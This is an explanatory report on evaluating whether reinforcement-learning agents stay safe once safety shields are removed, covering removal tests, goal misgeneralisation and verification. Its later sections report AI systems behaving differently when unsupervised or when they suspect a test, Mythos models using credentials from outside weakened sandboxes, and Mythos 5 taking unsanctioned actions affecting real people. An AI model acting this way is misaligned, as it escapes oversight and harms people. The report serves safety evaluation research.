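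Agents trained with the reward and no filter succeeded in 91.9 per cent of layouts. Adding the filter during training raised this by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.3 points for 1,000 layouts per agent. Nearly all of the 41-point improvement over the ordinary agent came from the reward.

The filter may have helped more under harder conditions. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with random disturbances to the robot's velocity, scaled to 20 per cent of its top speed. Success without a filter was then 91.7 per cent for the combined method and 87.6 per cent for the reward alone. This difference of 4.1 points is larger than its margin of error of about 2.7 points, but that margin covers only chance in the choice of layouts. Yang and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each agent, so a lucky training run could also explain the difference.

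Training with the reward alone still required the filter. Part of the reward depends on the size of the filter's correction, so the filter had to calculate that correction at every step. The comparison therefore shows only how much applying the correction helped, and applying it seems to have taught the agent little in the undisturbed task.

Even the combined method left the agent somewhat dependent on the filter. Turning the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, a sevenfold increase, although the success rate fell only slightly.

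Gadipudi and colleagues rebuilt CBF-RL on soft actor-critic and tested it on disc-shaped robots that had to cross an arena with circular obstacles. With one robot, the policies collided in at most 4 per cent of unfiltered episodes. With three robots that had momentum, they collided in between 23 and 67 per cent. When there were also four obstacles, the robots hardly ever reached their goals, even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalises approaching any obstacle or robot too fast, even though every route across a crowded arena approaches one. In one version, the robots collided in only 4.7 per cent of episodes, which would look fairly safe if collisions were the only measure, but they never reached a goal. The original method used PPO, so the change of algorithm may partly explain the poor results.

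### Teaching the missing states

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested versions of their method with parts removed, which helps to explain why policies fail without a filter. Their hardest test had four obstacles and three robots with momentum that could sense only what was nearby. They trained each version with three seeds and ran 100 unfiltered episodes per seed.

Ordinary soft actor-critic, trained behind the filter, reached every goal and collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes. The researchers then replaced the algorithm with implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value only of actions the robots actually carried out and trains the policy to imitate the better ones. Collisions fell to 8.0 per cent. Most of the collisions in this test therefore probably occurred because training wrongly credited unsafe proposals with the results of the filter's corrections.

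The remaining failures occurred because the policy had too little experience of imminent collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generated artificial states in which robots were about to collide, computed the filter's action in each, and trained the policy to copy it. No robot had to enter such a state during training. With this step added, neither algorithm produced any collisions in the test. The effect was clearer with 16 robots, a more crowded setting than any in training. Under both algorithms, robots trained without the artificial states collided in every episode. Adding the states reduced this to 13 per cent of episodes for soft actor-critic and 7 per cent for implicit Q-learning.

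The full method, with local sensing, had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its collision rate is about 0.17 per cent. But the episodes were split evenly across six settings, so the limit for any one setting is 1 per cent, and each setting used only three seeds. Policies that observed the whole arena did collide, in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, because they cut corners where two obstacles left a narrow gap. The local-sensing robots waited instead, and 5 to 7 per cent of them never reached their goals. The filter itself did little better, getting about 95 per cent of robots to their goals.

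### Switching the shield off gradually

Engineers can remove a shield gradually, by applying it less and less often, instead of all at once. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried both approaches in six simulated tasks in which the agent could not observe its whole situation. The shield, a mask, was on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. They then either switched it off or applied it at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks.

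| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The original caption describes these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals. Carr and colleagues report 5,000 episodes overall but don't say how many came after learning. There must have been at least 1,023, since the agents without a shield had that many violations. If there were 5,000, the violation rates after learning were 10 per cent for a sudden switch-off and 0.1 per cent for a gradual one. As long as both rows cover the same number of episodes, the rate for the gradual method was about a hundredth of the rate for the sudden one, whatever that number was.

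The agents kept learning for up to 4,000 episodes after the shield's removal began, so the experiment was not strictly a removal test. The final figures reflect both what the agents learned with the shield in place and what they learned from their own accidents. The shield was also still blocking some actions for part of the gradual switch-off, which partly explains the small number of violations during that period.

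Even so, there is good reason to expect the gradual method to work. While a mask blocks an action, that action gets no direct training signal. Suppose the mask on the walkway is off on one edge step in ten, and the robot still gives the sidestep a probability of 0.3. Without any mask, the average update to the sidestep's logit would be −0.39. With the mask off a tenth of the time, it is −0.039, which is small but still makes the sidestep less likely. As the mask is switched off more often, the signal gets stronger, and if the robot learns fast enough, the sidestep will be rare by the time the mask is gone.

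However, the method gives up the shield's main advantage, because the robot would fall on 3 per cent of its edge steps at that first stage. Falls during learning are harmless in a simulator but not on a real walkway. Engineers could make the hazard harmless for a while, for instance by hanging a net below the walkway.

### What may remain when the shield has gone

Evaluators who switch off a shield may leave some of its components running. Carr and colleagues' shield relied on a state estimator, a program that tracks every position the agent might be in. The agents in the switch-off experiment took the estimator's output as an input and continued to receive it after the shield was removed. Carr and colleagues note that the policy could not run without this input.

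Gadipudi and colleagues' robots get similar help. For each nearby obstacle or robot, the policy receives the value of the filter's barrier function and the direction in which it increases. The robot no longer needs the filter to correct its actions, but it still needs a program to compute the barrier function. This is a reasonable design, since distances are easy to compute, but it weakens the claim that the policy itself has learned to recognise the hazard. An error in the barrier function, such as an obstacle recorded as smaller than it is, would mislead the policy just as it would have misled the filter.

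If a policy takes the action mask as an input, as one of Kristensen and Burelli's did, evaluators should test it both with and without that input.

### Which robots would pass

Of the six robots with identical safe records, only the one that relies on the shield is sure to do badly when the shield is removed on the familiar walkway. A robot that passes this test may therefore still be passive, or be avoiding the paint or the penalty. It may also be shield-aware, if it could not tell that the shield was off.

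Penalty avoidance may explain the most successful policies. Yang and colleagues rewarded their policy for satisfying the filter's condition, and Gadipudi and colleagues trained theirs to copy the filter's outputs. In both simulations, the filter had an accurate map of every obstacle, so a policy could have passed by learning either the filter's rule or how to avoid collisions.

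## Behaviour in altered and unfamiliar environments

A removal test changes only the shield. The walkway stays as it was in training, with the drop, the red paint and the line on the shield's map all in the same place, so a robot can stay safe by responding to any one of them. To find out which one the robot responds to, evaluators have to build environments where the three are in different places.

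### Five kinds of change

The mildest change is to add noise by pushing the robot, wetting the floor or blurring its camera. The drop and the paint stay together, so noise shows how much room for error the robot leaves, but not which of the two it is avoiding. Noise is unfamiliar only if the robot trained without it. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested policies under the same random disturbances used in training.

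Moving the hazard tests whether an agent avoids the hazard itself or has only memorised its location or a route around it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal on a small grid without touching lava. The agent consistently solved the layout it had trained on but got stuck when the lava or the goal moved. Its policy was a human-readable decision tree, which showed that the agent had learned that one layout and not the general task.

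Changing how a hazard looks tests whether the agent responds to the hazard itself or only to its appearance. Evaluators learn most if they make one change at a time. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) does this with robots trained on demonstrations of two household tasks, varying the size, type or location of an obstacle. It reports averages over 20 runs. Even a perfect score in 20 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

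Evaluators can also introduce a new kind of hazard, such as a forklift. A robot that avoids every drop but walks into the forklift may still have internalised a rule against drops, so evaluators have to decide before the test which hazards the rule covers.

The last change is a larger reward for crossing the line. Suppose the robot collects parcels and can see what each is worth. In training, no parcel was worth more than 0.3 points and the intervention penalty was 0.5, so crossing the line for a parcel always meant a net loss. If evaluators place a parcel worth 2 points beyond the line, a robot that weighs the penalty against the parcel will cross. But a robot that learned to avoid the line because each fall lost it 1 point might cross too. The test therefore shows whether a robot will cross the line for a large enough reward, but not whether it learned to avoid the line because of the hazard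 or the penalty.

### Separating the drop from the paint

Suppose evaluators build four walkways. Two have a drop beside the path and two have firm ground, and one of each pair has a red line along the side. The evaluators switch off the shield, freeze the network and block the path with a crate, so that the robot can get past only by stepping over the side. The robot should stop if there is a drop and walk round the crate if the ground is firm. The shield's outdated map shows an edge in all four places, and the penalty-avoiding robot has learned to keep to that map.

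| Robot | Drop, red paint | Drop, no paint | Firm ground, red paint | Firm ground, no paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-avoiding | Stops | Stops | Walks round | Walks round |
| Penalty-avoiding | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Paint-avoiding | Stops | May fall | Stops | Walks round |

All three robots behave identically beside a painted drop, the only combination they met in training. The paint-avoiding robot can be identified by its behaviour on two of the other walkways. With a real robot, evaluators should start with the red line on firm ground, because the robot cannot fall there.

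An average over the four walkways would understate the problem. If the paint-avoiding robot falls in 40 per cent of crossings beside the unpainted drop and nowhere else, its average fall rate is 10 per cent. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures reliance on a misleading cue by the gap between the worst group and the average, which for the robot is 30 percentage points. The paper studies an agent that answers questions with either a web search or a Python interpreter. In training, a marker accompanied the factual questions, which usually needed a search. When the researchers added the marker to a mathematics question that needed a calculation, the agent searched the web.

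The penalty-avoiding robot differs from the hazard-avoiding one only on firm ground where the shield's map is wrong. Evaluators could also test a robot beside a real drop that the map omits, but the drop has to be new to the robot. If the robot had visited it during training, the shield would have let the robot fall, and the robot might have learned from the fall.

In the table, the penalty-avoiding robot looks the same as the passive robot because both stop at every crate. Evaluators can identify the passive robot by starting it at the edge, facing the drop, and requiring it to reach the far end. Stepping forward, its usual choice, would now make it fall, and standing still would keep it from arriving. Sidestepping would take it along the path.

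*Guardian* (2025) also tests agents from critical states and records how many steps pass before the first violation. The median was 9,634 steps for its own method and 4,156 for the best alternative. This measure does not account for task performance, so a robot that never moved would score best.

### When two goals coincide in training

The best-known experiments of this type concern goals rather than hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully but ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the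 new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that ran to the end of the level could have been moving right or heading for the wall. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. But the agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different cues from the same training. A critic that gives low values to states near a drop is therefore weak evidence that the policy will avoid the drop.

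The coin still influenced the agents' behaviour, since they missed it less often than a simulated policy that could not see it. A robot may likewise respond partly to the drop and partly to the paint. Its fall rate beside an unpainted drop will then lie between that of a robot responding only to the drop and that of one responding only to the paint.

Varied training can prevent goal misgeneralisation, but some tasks require more variation than others. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a cue until that location varied over quite a large area.

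Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why rare exceptions in training may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in a share α of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses points only in those mazes, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best score can therefore settle on this policy whenever α is no larger than ε. If 1 per cent of a robot's training crossings had an unpainted drop and training stopped within 2 per cent of the best score, a robot that avoided only paint would score well enough for training to stop.

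In the experiments, ordinary training needed exceptions in about 10 per cent of levels for two tasks and about 1 per cent for a third. Other methods sought out levels where the agent's score fell furthest short of the best possible score. The strongest of these worked when exceptions were as rare as one level in 100,000, but it had to calculate the best possible score for every level.

This remedy depends on a reliable reward in the exceptional levels, which some shields remove. If a shield replaces the sidestep with a step forward and imposes no penalty, a robot that avoids paint loses no reward at an unpainted drop, so adding more unpainted drops to its training may not help.

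It is also hard to guess which cue an agent will use. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found instead that shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, since a ranking fitted to some of them predicted its preference in about 90 per cent of the other pairs.

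Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another. After the second stage, they still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. A paint-avoiding robot retrained on unpainted edges may therefore still avoid paint to some extent.

### Safe policies in new surroundings

Policies trained to be safe are often less safe in new conditions. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies with eight algorithms that limit unsafe behaviour during training, then tested them without a shield. Each policy recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. It trained on one patient and then treated nine others with different physiologies. For seven algorithms, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range fell from 83–89 per cent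 to 74–78 per cent. The eighth improved slightly, from 37 to 39 per cent, but controlled glucose badly in both cases.

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on five maps with cylindrical obstacles. Their filter checks whether the robot could still stop in time if it carried on. They compared it with SEA-Nav, another navigation method, and with CBF-RL, in which Yang and colleagues combine a filter with a safety reward. They tested the robot on new maps that had more obstacles, then narrower gaps, and finally obstacles of other sizes and shapes. The table gives the share of successful episodes.

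| Method | Training maps, filter off | Training maps, filter on | Small change, filter on | Medium change, filter on | Large change, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 95.1% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| CBF-RL | 84.3% | 84.8% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| SEA-Nav | 89.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% |

On the training maps, CBF-RL performed almost the same with the filter off as with it on, so it passed the removal test. On the map with the largest change, it succeeded in fewer than a third of episodes, even with its filter on. Passing a removal test on familiar maps is evidently a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. But the filter was on in every run on the new maps, so either the policy or the filter could have caused a failure, and the results don't measure internalisation directly. Separating the two causes would require runs on the new maps with the filter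 off.

Cinun and Hu also trained a version of their robot without the reward for avoiding corrections. It succeeded less often than the original under the small change (95.6 per cent) but more often under the medium and large ones (94.4 and 76.2 per cent). One would expect this if the reward had taught the original robot something about how the filter behaved on the training maps that did not carry over to new ones. However, the reported variation is between evaluation seeds, not training runs, so a lucky training run could also explain the difference.

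### Trials on real robots

Real floors and sensors differ from simulated ones in ways that the experimenters did not choose. Yang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and then ran it on hardware with no filter. In one trial, an operator's velocity command directed the robot into obstacles, and the robot changed its velocity to go around them. This is a good test because a robot that obeyed the command would have collided. However, a separate program located the obstacles from camera data and approximated them as cylinders, so the policy did not have to recognise them in an image.

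On stairs, the robot could sense only its own body, not the terrain. It climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high, indoor steps 30 centimetres high, and concrete steps outdoors. A policy trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward caught its feet on the 30-centimetre steps and stumbled, so which of the two helped cannot be determined from this trial.

Yang and colleagues observed their robot adjusting its steps to the height and depth of the stairs, which counts against the possibility that it cleared them without detecting them, by always lifting its feet high. Measuring how high it lifts its feet on flat ground would test this possibility directly. Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts the robot made, so the trials show that it can climb these stairs without a filter, but not how reliably.

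Gadipudi and colleagues flew small quadrotors without a filter, using policies trained in simulation. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 24 per cent. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so the policies probably had much better information than on-board sensors would provide.

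### Searching for failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Evaluators would have needed over 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent was trained on, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall.

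To solve this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the risk of a fall from the starting pose. They used training records from earlier, clumsier versions of the agent, which fell often enough to provide the data. The evaluators then draw many starting poses, run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it falls. This took 33 episodes for the typical agent. In a driving simulator, the same method reduced the typical search from 1,000 episodes to 5.

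A targeted search exaggerates the failure rate, but evaluators can correct for this. Suppose one walkway in 1,000 has a sharp corner where the robot falls half the time, and it never falls elsewhere. Its true fall rate is 0.05 per cent. If evaluators use walkways with corners in half of 1,000 test crossings, they will see about 250 falls. Corners are 500 times as common in the test as they normally are, so evaluators count each fall as 1/500 of a fall. The corrected estimate is 0.5 falls per 1,000 crossings, or 0.05 per cent. This correction, called importance sampling, works whenever evaluators know how much more often they tested each situation than it normally occurs.

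The search relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. For an agent trained behind a shield, the training records contain interventions instead of falls, so the second network would miss the same dangers the shield misses. Evaluators could avoid this by running earlier versions of the agent unshielded in a simulator and recording their falls.

Repeating the starting poses that led to falls in training is less reliable. For one of the five humanoids, this found no falls because the agent had learned to handle those poses, although random testing showed that it could still fall. Uesato and colleagues' search is also restricted to starting conditions that could have occurred in training. It can find rare failures in familiar environments, but evaluators still have to think of unfamiliar environments to test.

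### Verifying every state in a region

Formal verification can cover every state in a region instead of a sample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes step-wise verification, which checks whether a policy would choose an unsafe action in any of a given set of states.

For example, suppose a simple policy receives the distance to the edge in metres, d, and the brightness of the light, b, from 0 to 1. Its score for the sidestep minus its score for a step forward is 4d + 0.5b − 1.5. Within 0.2 metres of the edge, this difference is largest when d is 0.2 and b is 1, where it is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.2. The policy therefore scores the step forward higher at every distance up to 0.2 metres and in any light. Test crossings alone could not prove this, however many were run.

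For a network with many layers, a verifier can calculate lower and upper bounds on each layer's outputs in turn. These bounds are often too wide because the method ignores how the outputs depend on each other. For example, if one unit outputs x and another outputs −x, their sum is always zero, but if x lies between 0 and 1, bounding each unit separately gives a range of −1 to 1 for the sum. A proof can therefore fail even though the policy is safe. A slower method expresses the network and the unsafe choice as logical constraints and searches the region for a state that satisfies both. Such a state is a counterexample, and if the verifier shows that none exists, the policy is safe throughout the region.

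As in a removal test, the result depends on how the robot picks its actions. A difference of −0.2 is enough to prevent the sidestep if the robot always takes its preferred action, but a robot that samples between these two actions would still sidestep about 45 per cent of the time. The difference would have to stay below about −6.9 to keep the probability of a sidestep below one in 1,000.

Verification also needs a precise description of the region. This is easy for distances and speeds but very hard for camera images, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that show an edge. Step-wise verification checks only the immediate action, so it does not rule out a step that is safe in itself but leads to a state from which the robot cannot recover. It also doesn't explain why the robot acts as it does, so a robot that avoids paint rather than the edge could pass verification in every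 state where the edge is painted.

### What a failure means

A robot may fall in a new environment because it lacks the disposition to avoid the hazard, because it failed to perceive the hazard, or because it lacked the skill to avoid it. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

Suppose a robot falls in 20 per cent of crossings on a wet walkway. To test its skill, evaluators can have it follow the same route on a wet floor with no drop and measure how far it slides. If it often slides far enough to have fallen from the walkway, the problem is probably grip or balance. To test its perception, they can simulate the wet walkway but give the network clear images without reflections. If the falls stop, the robot avoids drops it can see. If it keeps to the route on the wet floor but still walks off the simulated walkway with clear images, the most likely explanation is that it lacks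 a disposition to avoid drops. Where evaluators cannot supply clear images, they may have to look for signs of the hazard in the network's activations.

As a control, Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels separately from how often they missed a moved coin, so they could distinguish lack of skill from a wrong goal. They also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's route is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by fixed responses with no goal. On a small grid, an agent that headed for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

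Sometimes the new environment is too hard for any agent. Some of the test mazes in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments had no solution, so they took the score of agents trained only on the test type of maze as the highest to expect. A similar comparison would help interpret the diabetes results. The policies never observed a patient's insulin sensitivity, so a dose that was safe for the training patient could harm another without warning. If policies trained on many patients did well with the same observations, the original policies' problem would be their training rather than missing information. Kwon and colleagues give some reason to expect this. Their predictive shield estimated each patient's responses from past records, and adding it raised time in range by up to 14 percentage points.

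### What a success covers

Passing a test is evidence of safe behaviour only in situations like those tested, and performance can decline gradually as situations change. Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies with three robots and tested them without a safety filter on up to 20. In random layouts, the robots had no collisions in groups of up to eight. They collided in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes in groups of up to 16, and in 3.3 per cent in groups of 20.

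They also prove a bound that shows how a safety guarantee depends on the situations that training covered. For a robot whose policy sets its velocity directly, the probability of colliding with a given obstacle at any step is at most

C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)².

Here ν is the amount by which the policy breaks the filter's rule, averaged over the states used to train the policy to copy the filter. α is the filter's rate constant, and ρ is the safety margin around the obstacle. C is the largest factor by which the deployed robot visits any set of states more often than training sampled it.

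If α is 1 per second, the margin is 0.1 metres and the average of ν² is 0.0001, the bound is 1 per cent times C. If the robot meets every situation about as often as training sampled it, C is about 1 and the bound is about 1 per cent. If one narrow passage comes up 100 times as often, the bound rises to 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. If the robot meets a situation that training never sampled, no finite value of C exists, however well the robot performed everywhere else.

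## Agents that can tell whether the shield is there

Evaluators who switch off a shield assume that the agent acts in the test as it would in deployment. This assumption fails for the shield-aware robot and any other agent whose actions depend on an input that changes when the shield is switched off.

### Signs of a shield

An agent can tell most directly whether the shield is there if engineers feed the action mask to its network as an input. Suppose the robot's logits at the edge are 2 for a step forward and 0 for standing still, while the sidestep's logit is −3 if the mask forbids it and 1 if the mask permits it. With the usual mask as input, the network gives the sidestep a probability of about 0.6 per cent before the mask blocks anything. Evaluators can run two different removal tests on this same frozen network. If they stop enforcing the mask but leave the input connected, the robot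 will fall in about 6 per cent of crossings with ten edge steps. If they also change the input to a mask that permits everything, the probability of a sidestep rises to 24 per cent, and the robot will fall in 94 per cent of crossings.

Past interventions can also reveal the shield to an agent. Many policies receive their last few observations and actions, or carry forward a summary of earlier steps. If a robot with such a memory proposes a sidestep but then observes that it has moved forward along the path, its memory contains evidence that a shield is working. If its proposals stay safe only while it remembers a correction from the last 500 steps, and its memory carries over between crossings, it might complete the first three 100-step crossings after evaluators switch off the shield but fall on the seventh.

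An agent can also recognise a test from its setting. If a robot's shield is active only in a test hall with a particular floor, the robot could use the floor to tell whether the shield is there. Software agents can learn much more about their surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can access. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures.

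How much a policy relies on such a sign depends partly on how the sign varied in training. If a status light was on throughout, the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged relying on it, and the robot's behaviour with the light off is untrained. If the light was sometimes off, and unsafe proposals reduced the reward only when it was on, training would have rewarded the robot for behaving differently in the two cases.

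### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) isolates that second case in one of its simple grid environments, the absent-supervisor task. The agent has to reach a goal, and the shortest route crosses a yellow tile. A virtual coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. Stepping on the tile reduces the agent's reward by 30 points only if the supervisor is present. A hidden score, which measures what the designers actually want, always deducts the 30 points.

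The goal is worth 50 points and each step costs 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for a 4-by-5 grid, where the long way round takes nine steps and earns 41. The shortcut earns 47 without the supervisor, but its hidden score is only 17. The averages for three possible policies follow from these totals:

| Policy | Reward, supervisor present | Reward, supervisor absent | Average reward | Average hidden score |
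|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long way | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always crosses the tile | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Crosses the tile only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

The policy that depends on whether the supervisor is present earns the most reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm should find it. Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well across the grids, but they did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible reward. In this task, that failure means taking the long way round when the supervisor is present and crossing the tile when it is absent. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for optimising a score it never observes.

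They suggest two remedies. One is to penalise mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much you can learn about either from the other. The mutual information is one bit for the policy in the last row, because the route shows exactly how the coin landed. It is zero for the other two, so the measure detects inconsistency but doesn't distinguish an agent that is always careful from one that never is.

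The other remedy is to inspect at random, so that the agent always has an incentive to act as if it were being watched. If the agent cannot tell when it is being inspected, and inspections happen in a fraction q of episodes, the shortcut earns 47 − 30q on average, so the long way is better when q is above 0.2. At q = 0.1, the shortcut would earn 44 on average, and the agent should take it every time.

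The supervisor resembles an intervention penalty more than a shield, because it penalises the unsafe step without preventing it. However, engineers could reproduce the problem by accident if they sometimes switched off the walkway robot's shield during training, used a net to catch the robot, and left falls out of the reward. A visible status light would then let the robot distinguish crossings where the sidestep reduces its reward from crossings where it doesn't.

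An agent that has never been without its supervisor behaves differently. *Parenting* (2019), which describes a method for training agents with human guidance, trained an agent on this task with the supervisor always present, then removed the supervisor. The agent kept to the best safe route in 96 of 100 trials and walked into a wall in the other four. It had no incentive to exploit the supervisor's absence, but the unfamiliar view occasionally disrupted its behaviour. A shielded robot could also fail a removal test simply because what it observes is unfamiliar.

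### Changing the shield and its signs separately

An ordinary removal test often changes the shield and its signs together, so a fall could be due to either. Evaluators can separate them by testing all four combinations:

| | Status light on | Status light off |
|---|---|---|
| Shield on | Normal operation | Sham removal |
| Shield off | Blinded removal | Open removal |

In a blinded removal, evaluators stop the shield's corrections but leave everything the robot can observe unchanged, including the light and the mask input. If the robot falls in this test, it needed the corrections. If it falls only in the open removal, its behaviour depends on the light.

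However, a blinded robot behaves as it would with the shield on until it first proposes a forbidden action, so up to that point the test gives no information beyond what an intervention log would. After that, a robot with a memory may notice that the shield did not correct it. A shield-aware robot would pass a perfectly blinded test every time, because the test hides the shield's absence, which is what would make the robot misbehave.

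A sham removal is the better test for that robot. The evaluators turn off the light, leave the shield running and record what the robot proposes. They can do this on a real walkway because nothing can fall if the shield works. They would need about 280 crossings with the light on and 280 with it off to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 5 per cent in the share of crossings with an unsafe proposal. They should count only what happens up to the first correction, since a correction also reveals that the shield is running.

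If evaluators always test without the shield in the afternoon, they may blame its absence for falls caused by the low sun. Choosing the unshielded crossings at random prevents this error and gives a fair estimate of the average effect of removal under the conditions tested, but it doesn't hide the removal from the robot. The absent-supervisor task randomises the supervisor's presence, yet the agent can still observe in every episode whether the supervisor is there.

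### Language models that suspect a test

Evaluators can list a walkway robot's inputs and hold each one constant. With a language-model agent, almost any detail of a task could suggest a test, and the model's training data may include descriptions of such tests.

Anthropic tests its models in sandboxes that resemble a shield with a hole in it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Reaching outside is a broader category than using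 what is there. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour much less often than earlier models.

AISI found that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a result published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent may therefore not reflect a large improvement in the model's disposition.

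The two figures come from different tests, and a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. But the second figure could still affect how we interpret the first. Suppose the model had also suspected a test in 96 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, and had never used anything from outside in those. An overall rate of 3.1 per cent would then be compatible with a rate of 78 per cent in the scenarios where it suspected nothing. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1 per cent in both groups. We cannot tell these cases apart from the overall figure alone. Looking only at the unsuspecting runs would be of limited help, because there would be few of them and they would probably differ from the rest in other ways.

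Evaluators need to know how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect. The assessment does report that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, signs of test awareness inside the network were connected to a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for another recent model, Opus 5.5. But that figure doesn't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether a monitor is present.

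An incident during AISI's testing in July 2026 suggests that suspecting a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. The institute had given Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation was simulated. That seems right, because a model that mistakes a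 real situation for a simulation can do real damage. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Excluding transcripts in which a model mentions being tested does not settle such disputes, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's researchers examined the effect of recognition more directly in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing activity inside the network that accompanied test-like scenarios (described in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*). The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so at least part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Even with the suppression, it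 remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses further training to change a model's beliefs. It tests whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, over the wishes of users or developers. A model that seeks the grader's approval and one that follows those wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The penalty-avoiding and hazard-avoiding robots are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

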